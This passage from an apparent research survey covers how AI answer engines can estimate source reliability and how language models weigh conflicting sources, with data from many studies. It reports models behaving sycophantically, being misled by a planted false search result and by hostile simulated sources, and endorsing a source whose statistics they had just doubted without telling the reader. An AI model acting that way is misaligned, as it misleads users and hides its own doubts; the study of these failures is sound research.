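Eight forum posts would outweigh the authority, and ten would give "no" a probability of about 0.75. But if nine of the ten posters were just repeating the first, the ten posts would provide only as much evidence as one, and "yes" would have a probability of about 0.93. The formula can't distinguish these cases. To use it, a system needs information about how accurate each source is and which sources copied from others, and it usually has neither.

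### Ratings of websites by people

The most direct approach is to have people judge websites in advance. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria that the company's journalists mark as pass or fail:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish much false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
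| Corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Identifies who is in charge, and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors, with contact details or biographies | 5 |

NewsGuard considers a site unreliable if it scores below 60. A site that failed the two most heavily weighted criteria but passed the other seven would score exactly 60. NewsGuard would describe it as "Credible with Exceptions", even though visitors would risk being misled on important topics. In practice, such a site would probably also fail the criterion for corrections or the one for headlines.

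Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives news outlets a factual score on which 0 is best and 10 is worst:

factual score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and count uncorrected errors that fact-checkers found in the past five years. Lower scores are better. An outlet with four such errors and perfect marks for everything else would score 1.6, rated "High" for factual reporting. But an outlet with no errors that hid who owned, funded and wrote it could score 2.5, rated only "Mostly Factual".

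Both systems therefore measure good editorial practice as well as accuracy, which is reasonable because readers have less reason to trust a site that hides its owner. But neither score is the share of a site's statements that are right, so an answer engine can't enter a NewsGuard score of 95 into the formula as an accuracy of 0.95.

Counting failed fact checks also penalises large outlets, because they publish more and attract more scrutiny. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a technical document from a nonprofit that checks scientific claims, reports that the BBC appeared more than 100 times in its database of fact-checked pages. The BBC appeared that often because it publishes so much and because its guests don't have to follow its editorial rules. Science Feedback adjusted for this by dividing each site's total by its traffic. Media Bias/Fact Check's published formula has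 no such adjustment.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of perennial sources, which are sources whose use they have often debated. The English list summarises each debate and usually gives a verdict of reliable, unreliable or no consensus. Science Feedback, which merged 28 sets of ratings, counted 685 domains on it. To turn the verdicts into numbers, it started with 0.875 for reliable, 0.5 for no consensus and 0.125 for unreliable, then adjusted the scores to fit the wording of the summaries. This conversion loses some information, because a score of 0.5 could mean that editors disagree about a source or that they agree it is mediocre.

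Raters mostly agree on which sites are better than others. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual sites can still get very different scores. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the news site Common Dreams scored 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 with a group of professional fact-checkers.

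Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into a single score for 11,520 domains, estimating the missing ratings from the existing ones. Combining ratings reduces the influence of any one rater's bias but can't remove a bias that all raters share.

Dividing sources into reliable and unreliable at a cut-off score also gives small rating changes too much influence. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* examined ratings from 2019 to 2024 and found that a few high-traffic sites, such as Breitbart and Germany's Bild, score close to the cut-off of 60, so a small change in their scores can change a study's results. An answer engine that excluded every site below 60 could likewise add or drop a major source because of one new rating.

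### Sites without a rating

NewsGuard says in *News Reliability Ratings* that it covers more than 35,000 sources, which attract over 95% of online engagement with news. Media Bias/Fact Check had 9,850 active sources in July 2026, according to its *About This Data* page. But answer engines cite much more than news, and Xu and colleagues found no score for many of the references in Google's AI Overviews, even after combining several sets of ratings.

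When a site has no rating, a system can use the type of web address instead. Microsoft, which shows NewsGuard's ratings to students, marks unrated American government and university sites as "Likely trustworthy". This covers many sites that NewsGuard hasn't rated, but the label is based on who may register the address, and a university's domain can hold a student's personal page as well as its medical school's advice.

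New sites are harder to deal with. Raters are unlikely to have assessed the invented Texas energy company's website before the first person asked an answer engine about it. Treating every unrated site as unreliable would block that website, but it would also block a new clinic's opening hours and a small museum's account of its own collection.

Media Bias/Fact Check regularly removes satire and imposter sites from its data, so an unrated site might be excellent but obscure, or a known fake. NewsGuard keeps satire sites in its database with a satire label and no score, which is more useful to an answer engine because it records genre separately from reliability.

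### Estimating accuracy and truth together

Software can also estimate accuracy by comparing what sources say, without asking people to rate them. The difficulty is that a system needs to know which facts are true to tell which sources are accurate, and needs to know which sources are accurate to tell which facts are true. Truth discovery methods start with a guess and alternate between the two. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a project at Google, describe the basic procedure:

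1. Give every source the same accuracy A, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources that give each answer. A source's weight is ln(nA ÷ (1 − A)), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. The probability of an answer is e^(its total), divided by the sum of the same quantity for all possible answers.
3. Set each source's new accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
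4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

With one possible wrong answer, the weight is the same as in the road example. When there are more possible wrong answers, agreement counts for more, because independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Suppose websites X, Y and Z each answer two yes-or-no questions. They agree on the first, but Z disagrees with the other two on the second. After one round of the procedure, the estimated accuracy of X and Y rises from 0.80 to 0.89, and Z's falls to 0.59. After two rounds, the estimates are 0.98 and 0.51. The procedure now gives Z's second answer almost no chance of being right, although it has only compared the three sites' answers with each other. The estimates would be the same if Y had copied X and both were wrong.

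Dong and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The software misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so their model estimated the two kinds of error separately to avoid lowering a site's score for the software's mistakes. The model produced scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

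The researchers then manually checked 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a page. Conversely, 14 of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. So the method measured something other than popularity. However, the manual check covered only high-scoring sites, so it doesn't show how many trustworthy sites scored badly.

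Of the 15 sites that failed the check, 12 had too few nontrivial facts. A website about Hindi films, for example, could earn a high score by stating thousands of times that a film is in Hindi, which is no evidence that its box-office figures are right.

When the researchers set the sources' initial accuracies using Freebase, a database of facts, instead of giving every source 0.8, the average squared error of the model's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. An answer engine could similarly start from a small set of carefully checked facts or human ratings.

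The method assumes that each question has a single true answer, so it works better for birthplaces than for contested claims. If most sources dated the disputed fortress to the ninth century, the method would treat the archaeologists who favour the eleventh as inaccurate. It also assumes that sources are independent. Methods for detecting copying existed in 2015, but Dong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet made them work for billions of pages.

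### Questioning each source separately

With language models, a system can compare sources without first turning their pages into a database of facts. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) built such a system, RA-RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. RA-RAG keeps each source's documents separate and has the model answer from one source at a time, whereas ordinary RAG searches all documents together.

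Before anyone uses the system, it puts a set of test questions to every source. If a source's documents don't support the model's answer, software replaces it with "I don't know", so that the source gets neither credit nor blame for something the model remembered or made up. Other software groups answers that mean the same thing. The system then takes a vote on each question, with all sources equal at first. A source's estimated reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winning answers, leaving out each "I don't know". Its new weight is

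v = Nw − 1

where N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. When a user asks a question, it works down the list from the most reliable source, stops once it has found four with relevant documents, and takes a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 sources, stopping early cut the average number of calls to the model from 1,000 to 8.7 per question, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

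These weights differ from log-odds, and the result depends on the choice of N. The road example has only two possible answers, so N = 2. The highway authority then has a weight of 0.9 and each forum post 0.2. "Yes" still wins, but five posts would be enough to outvote the authority, compared with eight under log-odds. If N were the number of sources, 4, the three posts would win by 4.2 to 2.8.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources. In the hardest test there were nine, some of them hostile sources that gave correct information 10% of the time, and the rest right 90% of the time. These are the percentages of questions from one dataset that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

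| Hostile sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

Weighting made a large difference when most sources were hostile, but none when only one was. With seven hostile sources, RA-RAG did as well as a system given every source's true reliability.

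Two good sources could outvote seven hostile ones in the simulation because each hostile source chose one of nine wrong answers at random, so they seldom agreed. Each source also covered only 60% of the questions. On average, the right answer would therefore get 1.5 votes and each wrong answer about 0.4. If all the hostile sources had repeated the same falsehood, it would have received nearly four votes, and RA-RAG would probably have rated the hostile sources as reliable. Real propaganda often relies on such repetition, as when the Pravda network republishes the same stories on many websites.

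The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, by having GPT-4o-mini check their claims against Google News. The estimates were fairly close to the results of human fact-checking:

| Source | Estimated share of true claims | Share according to fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
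| X account | 66.0% | 73.8% |

This was easier than rating most websites. The politicians' claims all came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so news about them was plentiful, and some of the articles may have repeated PolitiFact's verdicts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to check against. The method also relies on past behaviour, so a reliable account would keep its good score for some time after a hacker took it over.

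### Agreement between the documents for one question

Unlike RA-RAG, which needs a history of each source's answers, *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores documents using only the other documents retrieved for the same question. It is based on weak supervision, which combines many imperfect judges, here the documents, and uses the agreement between them to estimate how good each one is.

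Software first turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts are close together. The method imagines a perfectly true document that nobody has seen and assumes that most of the retrieved documents are close to it. For any three documents i, j and k, it estimates how far i is from the truth as

distance of i from the truth = ½(δij + δik − δjk)

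where δij is the squared distance between documents i and j. The credibility score is 1 divided by the result. For example, suppose the first two documents are close together, with a squared distance of 2, and the third is 10 from each. The first two are then 1 from the truth and get a score of 1. The third is 9 from the truth and gets a score of 0.11.

The system can add "low", "medium" or "high" credibility labels to the prompt, or directly change how much attention the model gives each document. Adding the labels raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on four sets of short questions by 1.8 to 7.0 percentage points. Results for Gemma 7B varied much more, with a gain of 21.5 points on one set and a loss of 4.0 on another.

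The paper's headline gain of 26.86% appears to come from Mistral Nemo on the HotpotQA question set, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 72.5%. That result came from using CrEst together with InstructRAG, an existing method in which the model reasons about each document's relevance. InstructRAG alone reached 64.8%, so CrEst added less than eight points.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding false documents. Many of the unhelpful documents in such tests are distractors that lack the answer. Similarity is a good way to find off-topic documents, but it does not reliably detect errors in relevant ones. For example, two ferry timetables that differ only in whether bicycles travel free in August would have nearly identical embeddings.

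Adila and colleagues warn that CrEst can fail when more than half the documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, and it may be on average, but it is common in data voids, where answer engines have made some of their most embarrassing mistakes. In the Cwmbran roundabouts case, the copied stories agreed with one another, and the page with the author's note that the story was a prank would have been the outlier.

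### Using a score to rank pages or guide the model

Once a system has a reliability score, the simplest way to use it is in ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a prior, a number that represents how reliable its type of source usually is:

score = similarity × prior

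For health questions, the system uses reliability priors set by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. It retrieves 15 documents by similarity, reorders them by the new score and keeps the top five.

On ten questions and 120 documents, the share of the top five that was relevant rose from 48% to 72%. But a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, whatever its source, so we can infer little about reliability from this increase. The share of the top five taken up by the ten misleading documents that the researchers had planted is a better measure. It fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The researchers had also given these documents low priors by accurately labelling them as user posts or AI-generated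 pages, and documents with false labels were harder to keep out of the top five.

Multiplication can also rank a good page too low. A forum post with a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.36, below a government page with a similarity of 0.45, which would score about 0.41. That ranking may be right for a question about drug interactions, but not for one about a bicycle's gears. The priors therefore need to depend on the subject, as Seo and colleagues' suitability grid does.

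Another option is to keep doubtful documents and teach the model to treat them with caution. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls this credibility-aware generation. The researchers marked documents as high, medium or low credibility and gave GPT-3.5 questions with their correct answers. GPT-3.5 wrote explanations that referred to the marks, and the researchers trained smaller models on about 15,000 of these examples. In training, the marks reflected only how relevant a document was. In the tests, they could also reflect its age and source, and a document got the lowest mark that any of these factors justified.

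One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news and mixed real articles with fakes that language models had written. An ordinary version of Mistral 7B got 20.4% right without marks, which is worse than guessing among the four options, and 31.5% with them. A version trained to use the marks got 61.3%. Marks lowered the score of another model without that training, Llama 2 70B, from 43.0% to 27.9%. All these models are several generations old.

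Part of the improvement probably came from extra training of any kind. A model with ordinary fine-tuning that was also given the marks scored 38.3%, compared with 44.2% for the smallest Llama-based model trained to use them. The researchers also knew which articles were fake and marked them accordingly. In a real system, the marks would come from one of the methods above, and a model trained to follow them would repeat that method's errors.

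### What one score per site hides

A site's average can be a poor guide to a particular page. Microsoft warns teachers that the Seattle Times has a perfect score from NewsGuard but, like most newspapers, also publishes opinion pieces. Iceland's Vísir had the same problem. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites, conversely, often republish accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press. Science Feedback considers a single score meaningless for social media platforms.

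Finer scores would help, and Dong and colleagues designed their system to allow them. It could score a whole site, a site's statements about one attribute (such as dates of birth), or a single page's statements about that attribute. In principle, a football magazine could then have separate scores for transfer fees and injuries. But 74% of the web addresses in their data had fewer than five facts, too few to judge accuracy, so the system merged such pages with others from the same site.

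Even a perfect accuracy score for each site and subject would not show that the parking permits for dogs were a joke, and the newspaper's good record would make a system more likely to treat them as real.

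## Do language models weigh sources sensibly?

A reliability score helps only if the model that writes the answer uses it. Most models get no such score and have to rely on clues in the retrieved text when sources disagree. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 show that models respond to who makes a claim, but repetition, popularity and technical-sounding language can influence them just as much. A model can also identify a source as flawed and still follow it.

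### What persuaded models in 2024

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on contentious questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. In each test, a model saw two paragraphs from web pages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

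Wan and colleagues found that a paragraph's win rate depended most on how closely it matched the question. Adding an opening line saying the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral made little difference or lowered it. When the models were asked how convincing each paragraph was, their ratings had little relation to the win rates. The paragraphs came without web addresses, so the test couldn't show whether the models took the publisher into account.

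### Official sources usually win

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how the source itself affects 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. It used invented facts and sources so that the models couldn't rely on memory.

Each question came with two tables that differed in one detail. For example, one table might say that a fictional Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 and the other on 14 August 1987. The first might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the second from a social media user. The model had to choose answer A or B, and the researchers calculated

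source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives table A's answer. Suppose a model is evenly split between the two dates when the tables have no sources, and gives the registry's date a probability of 0.62 when they do. Its preference for the registry is 0.12, or 12 points. The researchers averaged this over 7,440 pairs of tables, in both orders because many models favour a particular position.

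Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All the models preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, but academic titles made little difference.

This ranking is a reasonable default, since a civil registry is a good source for a date of birth. But no ranking suits every question. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

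### Repetition reverses the ranking

The researchers then gave the social media claim more support, while the government agency's table still appeared once. They measured how far this moved the models' source preference:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
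| One table naming two users | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to preferring the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice, but they still preferred the government agency when two users shared one table. The repeated text therefore mattered much more than the number of people behind it. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as a second user with a separate table.

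Answer engines often retrieve the same claim from several pages, such as five lifestyle sites that have each rewritten one press release. The experiment used identical tables, so it doesn't show how strongly models respond to rewritten copies.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept one copy of Gemma 3 4B unchanged as a "teacher" and trained another, the "student", to minimise

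loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The teacher's input never repeated a table. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The student model was trained with newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested on government agencies and social media users with a prompt about credibility. When a government table competed with one with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The preference for the government table fell less, from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size.

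When government sources were compared with social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for government sources rose from 3.4 to 9.1. These averages imply that repeating the social media claim would still reduce that preference to about two points. The researchers note that deleting duplicates would also have worked in their simple setting, though it is harder on the web, where copies differ.

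### Reliable outlets and popular ones

Models may distinguish a registry from a social media account more easily than a good news site from a bad one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, with 132 real news sites. They asked questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then told the model that a named site had given a figure between a third of the true value and three times it, and measured how far the model changed its answer.

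A sensible model would move its answer further toward a figure from a more reliable site, and most of the 299 American chatbot users in the researchers' survey agreed. The models did this only about as often as chance would predict. A site's popularity affected their answers roughly twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at resisting figures that would make their answers less accurate, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

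A model might misjudge a site's reliability, or judge it correctly but not use that judgement. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), work by Ashkinaze and colleagues separates these two failures. One instruction that helped was to rate a site's reliability before answering, which suggests that the models were partly failing to use their judgements.

The reliability measure was Lin and colleagues' combined rating, which covers a site's general record. It may be a weak indicator of whether a site is right about Angolan classrooms in 1984.

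### Too much weight for weak sources

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user, even when the user is wrong. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, added a sentence in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who seemed to be making the claim.

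The models adopted a wrong answer much more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it was the user's own opinion. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Results from a lookup tool were particularly influential, which matters for answer engines because their search results also reach the model through a tool.

These models respond to signs of reliability in the right direction, but they can still get the amount of weight badly wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a prediction from a source described as right 25% of the time. That is no better than guessing, so the log-odds formula gives it a weight of ln(3 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75) = 0. Both models still moved substantially towards the prediction, even when the source's stated accuracy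 was 0%, which should have ruled that option out. Putting a reliability score in the prompt therefore doesn't ensure that a model will use it properly. The credibility marks that Pan and colleagues tested also worked best with models trained to use them.

Making a model more sceptical in general also makes it reject more useful corrections. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models changed their answers when half the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a credible source, they adopted 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected many useful corrections. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered both rates as well.

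The researchers found a possible reason in two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. From each model's billions of parameters, they chose 1,000 solely to reduce sycophancy and set them to zero. This also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed about the same.

### Impossible statistics

A source can also look more reliable than it is. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) tested whether models notice statistics that can't be right. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different figures, then had to give its own estimate. The chats were about customer retention, advertising returns or the spread of a disease.

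One source, an analyst, was the focal source, meaning the one whose influence the researchers measured. They varied how the analyst supported the figure and calculated a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (estimate − consensus) ÷ (focal value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and an SPI of 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure.

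In one trial, the consensus was that a company kept about 82% of its customers, but the analyst said 49%. The analyst gave a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, based on 2,400 accounts. A sample of that size would normally give an interval about four percentage points wide, so this one was far too narrow. Sonnet 4.5 noticed, and its reasoning included the words "Something seems off". It then gave an estimate of 52% to 55%. Taking the midpoint, 53.5%:

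SPI = (53.5 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82) = −28.5 ÷ −33 ≈ 0.86

Sonnet had moved 86% of the way from the consensus to a figure whose support it had just questioned.

When the researchers showed the models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. But when the models combined sources, impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did, on average across the three subjects, although ideally they would not have increased it at all.

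The results behind that average differ widely between subjects. In advertising, no model identified the flaw in more than 23% of reviews, so the models mostly lacked the ability to catch it. In customer retention, some models discounted the bad statistics. When asked which source was most credible, Opus 4.5 chose the analyst in 98% of trials with a valid interval, but in only 52% of trials with an impossible one.

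The disease trials support Pradhan and Goley more clearly. Opus 4.5 identified an implausibly high correlation in 96% of reviews, yet it chose the analyst as the most credible source in 100% of trials with that correlation, compared with 98% of trials with a plausible one.

The models gave little weight to an analyst who described a method unsuited to the task, so technical language alone had little effect. Remarks that revealed a conflict of interest, such as that a bank's analyst had priced the company's previous funding round, changed the SPI by only 0.018 on average, whereas adding a valid method and statistics changed it by 0.445. The remarks were brief and indirect, so a plainer disclosure might have had more effect.

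### Why prompts to verify also hurt good evidence

A company can change a prompt much more easily than it can retrain a model, but prompts don't always have much effect, as the Icelandic service's list of trusted domains showed. Pradhan and Goley tried telling the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. They also tried a checklist that named the kinds of error in the experiment. Each cell below gives the SPI with impossible statistics, then with valid ones:

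| Model | No extra prompt | Told to verify | Given the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.43, 0.63 | 0.28, 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.72 | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.19, 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.26, 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.81 |

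The instruction to verify lowered the influence of valid statistics in every model. For Sonnet, it lowered their influence slightly more than that of impossible ones. The researchers call the result of their prompts blanket scepticism. The checklist did somewhat better, widening the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, but writing one requires knowing in advance what errors to expect.

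One likely reason for the general scepticism is that models find fault when asked to look for it. In the separate reviews, all six models also criticised every valid claim.

The researchers also looked for a cause inside Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity for one subject and tested them on another. While the models were combining sources, the probes could distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable ones, scoring 0.83 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.52 and 0.56 at distinguishing valid statistics from impossible ones. If a model has no general signal for whether the numbers make sense, a prompt can make it give statistics less weight without helping it pick out the bad ones. The signal might still exist in a form the probes couldn't detect.

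### What the reader doesn't learn

These failures affect both which claims an answer engine accepts and what it tells readers. In the customer retention trials, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the impossible interval between 12% and 29% of the time. Even then, they endorsed the source in 48% to 77% of cases. The researchers couldn't see GPT-5.4's reasoning.

In one disease trial, Opus 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that a correlation of 0.97 could be a sign of overfitting, which means fitting a model too closely to its data. It then cited the same correlation as a reason to rely on the source. A reader who saw only the second statement would have no warning that the source was doubtful.

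Asking the model to rate its sources separately wouldn't necessarily fix this. When Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, the answers contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. An answer engine could therefore correctly label a forum post as weak evidence while still basing its answer on that post. To check for this, it could write the answer again without the post and see whether the conclusion changed.

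### Do these results apply to web answers?

The models in the study by Schuster and colleagues had to choose one of two answers without reasoning first, whereas an answer engine could report both and name the source of each. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom favoured it, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on forcing a choice, but this test didn't involve written answers either.

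In the workplace chats, the models could do some reasoning, but they always had four sources and had to answer with a single number. They couldn't look for more evidence, and they may treat a colleague's message differently from a web page.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models in conditions closer to real use. The models could search and read freely in four small, fictional versions of the web, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. In half the trials, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results. With that article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The models remained confident in their answers and hardly searched any more. People using the same search tool were right 93% of the time with the false article present, although the sample was small and came from only one of the fictional webs.

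The false claim usually appeared in only one article, while several others supported the truth, so repetition should have helped the models. The false article's position at the top may have outweighed that. Its relevance may have too, since it was written specifically for the question, and Wan and colleagues found that relevance was persuasive. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

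Their test was harder than the real web in one way, because the models couldn't recognise any of the sites. But answer engines face the same difficulty with new or obscure sites, such as the one for the invented Texas energy company.

Newer models may do better, but these studies give little reason to assume so. Only Shapira and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and they used short multiple-choice questions. Pradhan and Goley followed OLMo 3 through four stages of training. The difference in SPI between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, but the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Training made the model better at recognising a sound method but barely improved its use of the numbers.

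## How should an answer report claims that sources dispute?

Retrieved pages can disagree because one is out of date, because they answer slightly different questions, because experts or opinions differ, or because one is wrong. Each reason calls for a different answer. An answer engine that confuses errors with disputes will either make a false claim look respectable or leave readers unaware that informed people disagree.

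### Why retrieved pages disagree

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted questions by how the retrieved pages relate to one another. For each type they proposed a response, based on how a person would usually handle it:

| Type | Example question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the answers, such as the largest by area and the busiest |
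| Conflicting opinions or research | Are humans fundamentally good or evil? | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest figure and, optionally, mention older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Ignore the false page and answer from reliable ones |

The researchers separate complementary answers from conflicting ones by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all of them. Someone can accept both that a Saudi airport covers the most land and that Atlanta's handles the most passengers, so an answer shouldn't present the two claims as conflicting.

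The third type covers two kinds of question that need different treatment. No experiment could settle whether humans are fundamentally good, so a fair summary of the main positions is a complete answer. But Cattan and colleagues also include questions such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. Drug trials differ in size and quality, so readers need to know which side has the better evidence, and a neutral summary can leave that out.

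### Does it help to name the type?

The study covered 458 questions, with about nine Google results for each. Two annotators independently labelled each question's type and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. Six models or model versions then wrote answers, and a language model judged whether each answer handled the conflict appropriately. Its judgments matched human judgments on 89% of a sample.

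With an ordinary prompt, between 59.4% and 68.3% of answers were appropriate. Giving the models the correct type raised the rate by 24 percentage points on average. A deployed system has no annotators and has to predict the type itself, which raised the rate by 9 points. These are the percentages of appropriate answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning:

| Type | Ordinary prompt | With predicted type | With correct type |
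|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

The published figures imply that all of the net gain from predicting the type came from the last row. When the model didn't predict the type, it often gave only one view or strongly favoured one. But when the pages agreed, predicting the type made answers slightly worse, so a prompt that helps a model report real disputes can also make it hedge about settled facts.

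*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) retested 406 of the same questions and found smaller benefits. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the correct type 61.3% of the time, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash 70.0%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers, using its own predicted types raised the share of appropriate answers from 87.9% to 91.6%, and using the correct types raised it to 95.3%. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, predicted types made no significant difference, but correct types still helped.

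The starting rate of 87.9% is much higher than the 65.7% that Cattan and colleagues reported for the same model, mainly because the new judge was more lenient. The measured size of the problem therefore depends heavily on the judge. The judges in the retest also didn't see the retrieved pages, so they couldn't check whether an answer described each side accurately.

Only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues created more cases by taking 96 questions on which the pages agreed and rewriting one page for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly labelled 52.1% of these cases as misinformation, labelled 28.1% as having no conflict, and assigned the wrong type of conflict to the remaining 19.8%. If it labelled a false page as one side of a debate, an answer written to suit that label would present the error as a legitimate view.

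### Do models tell readers about a dispute?

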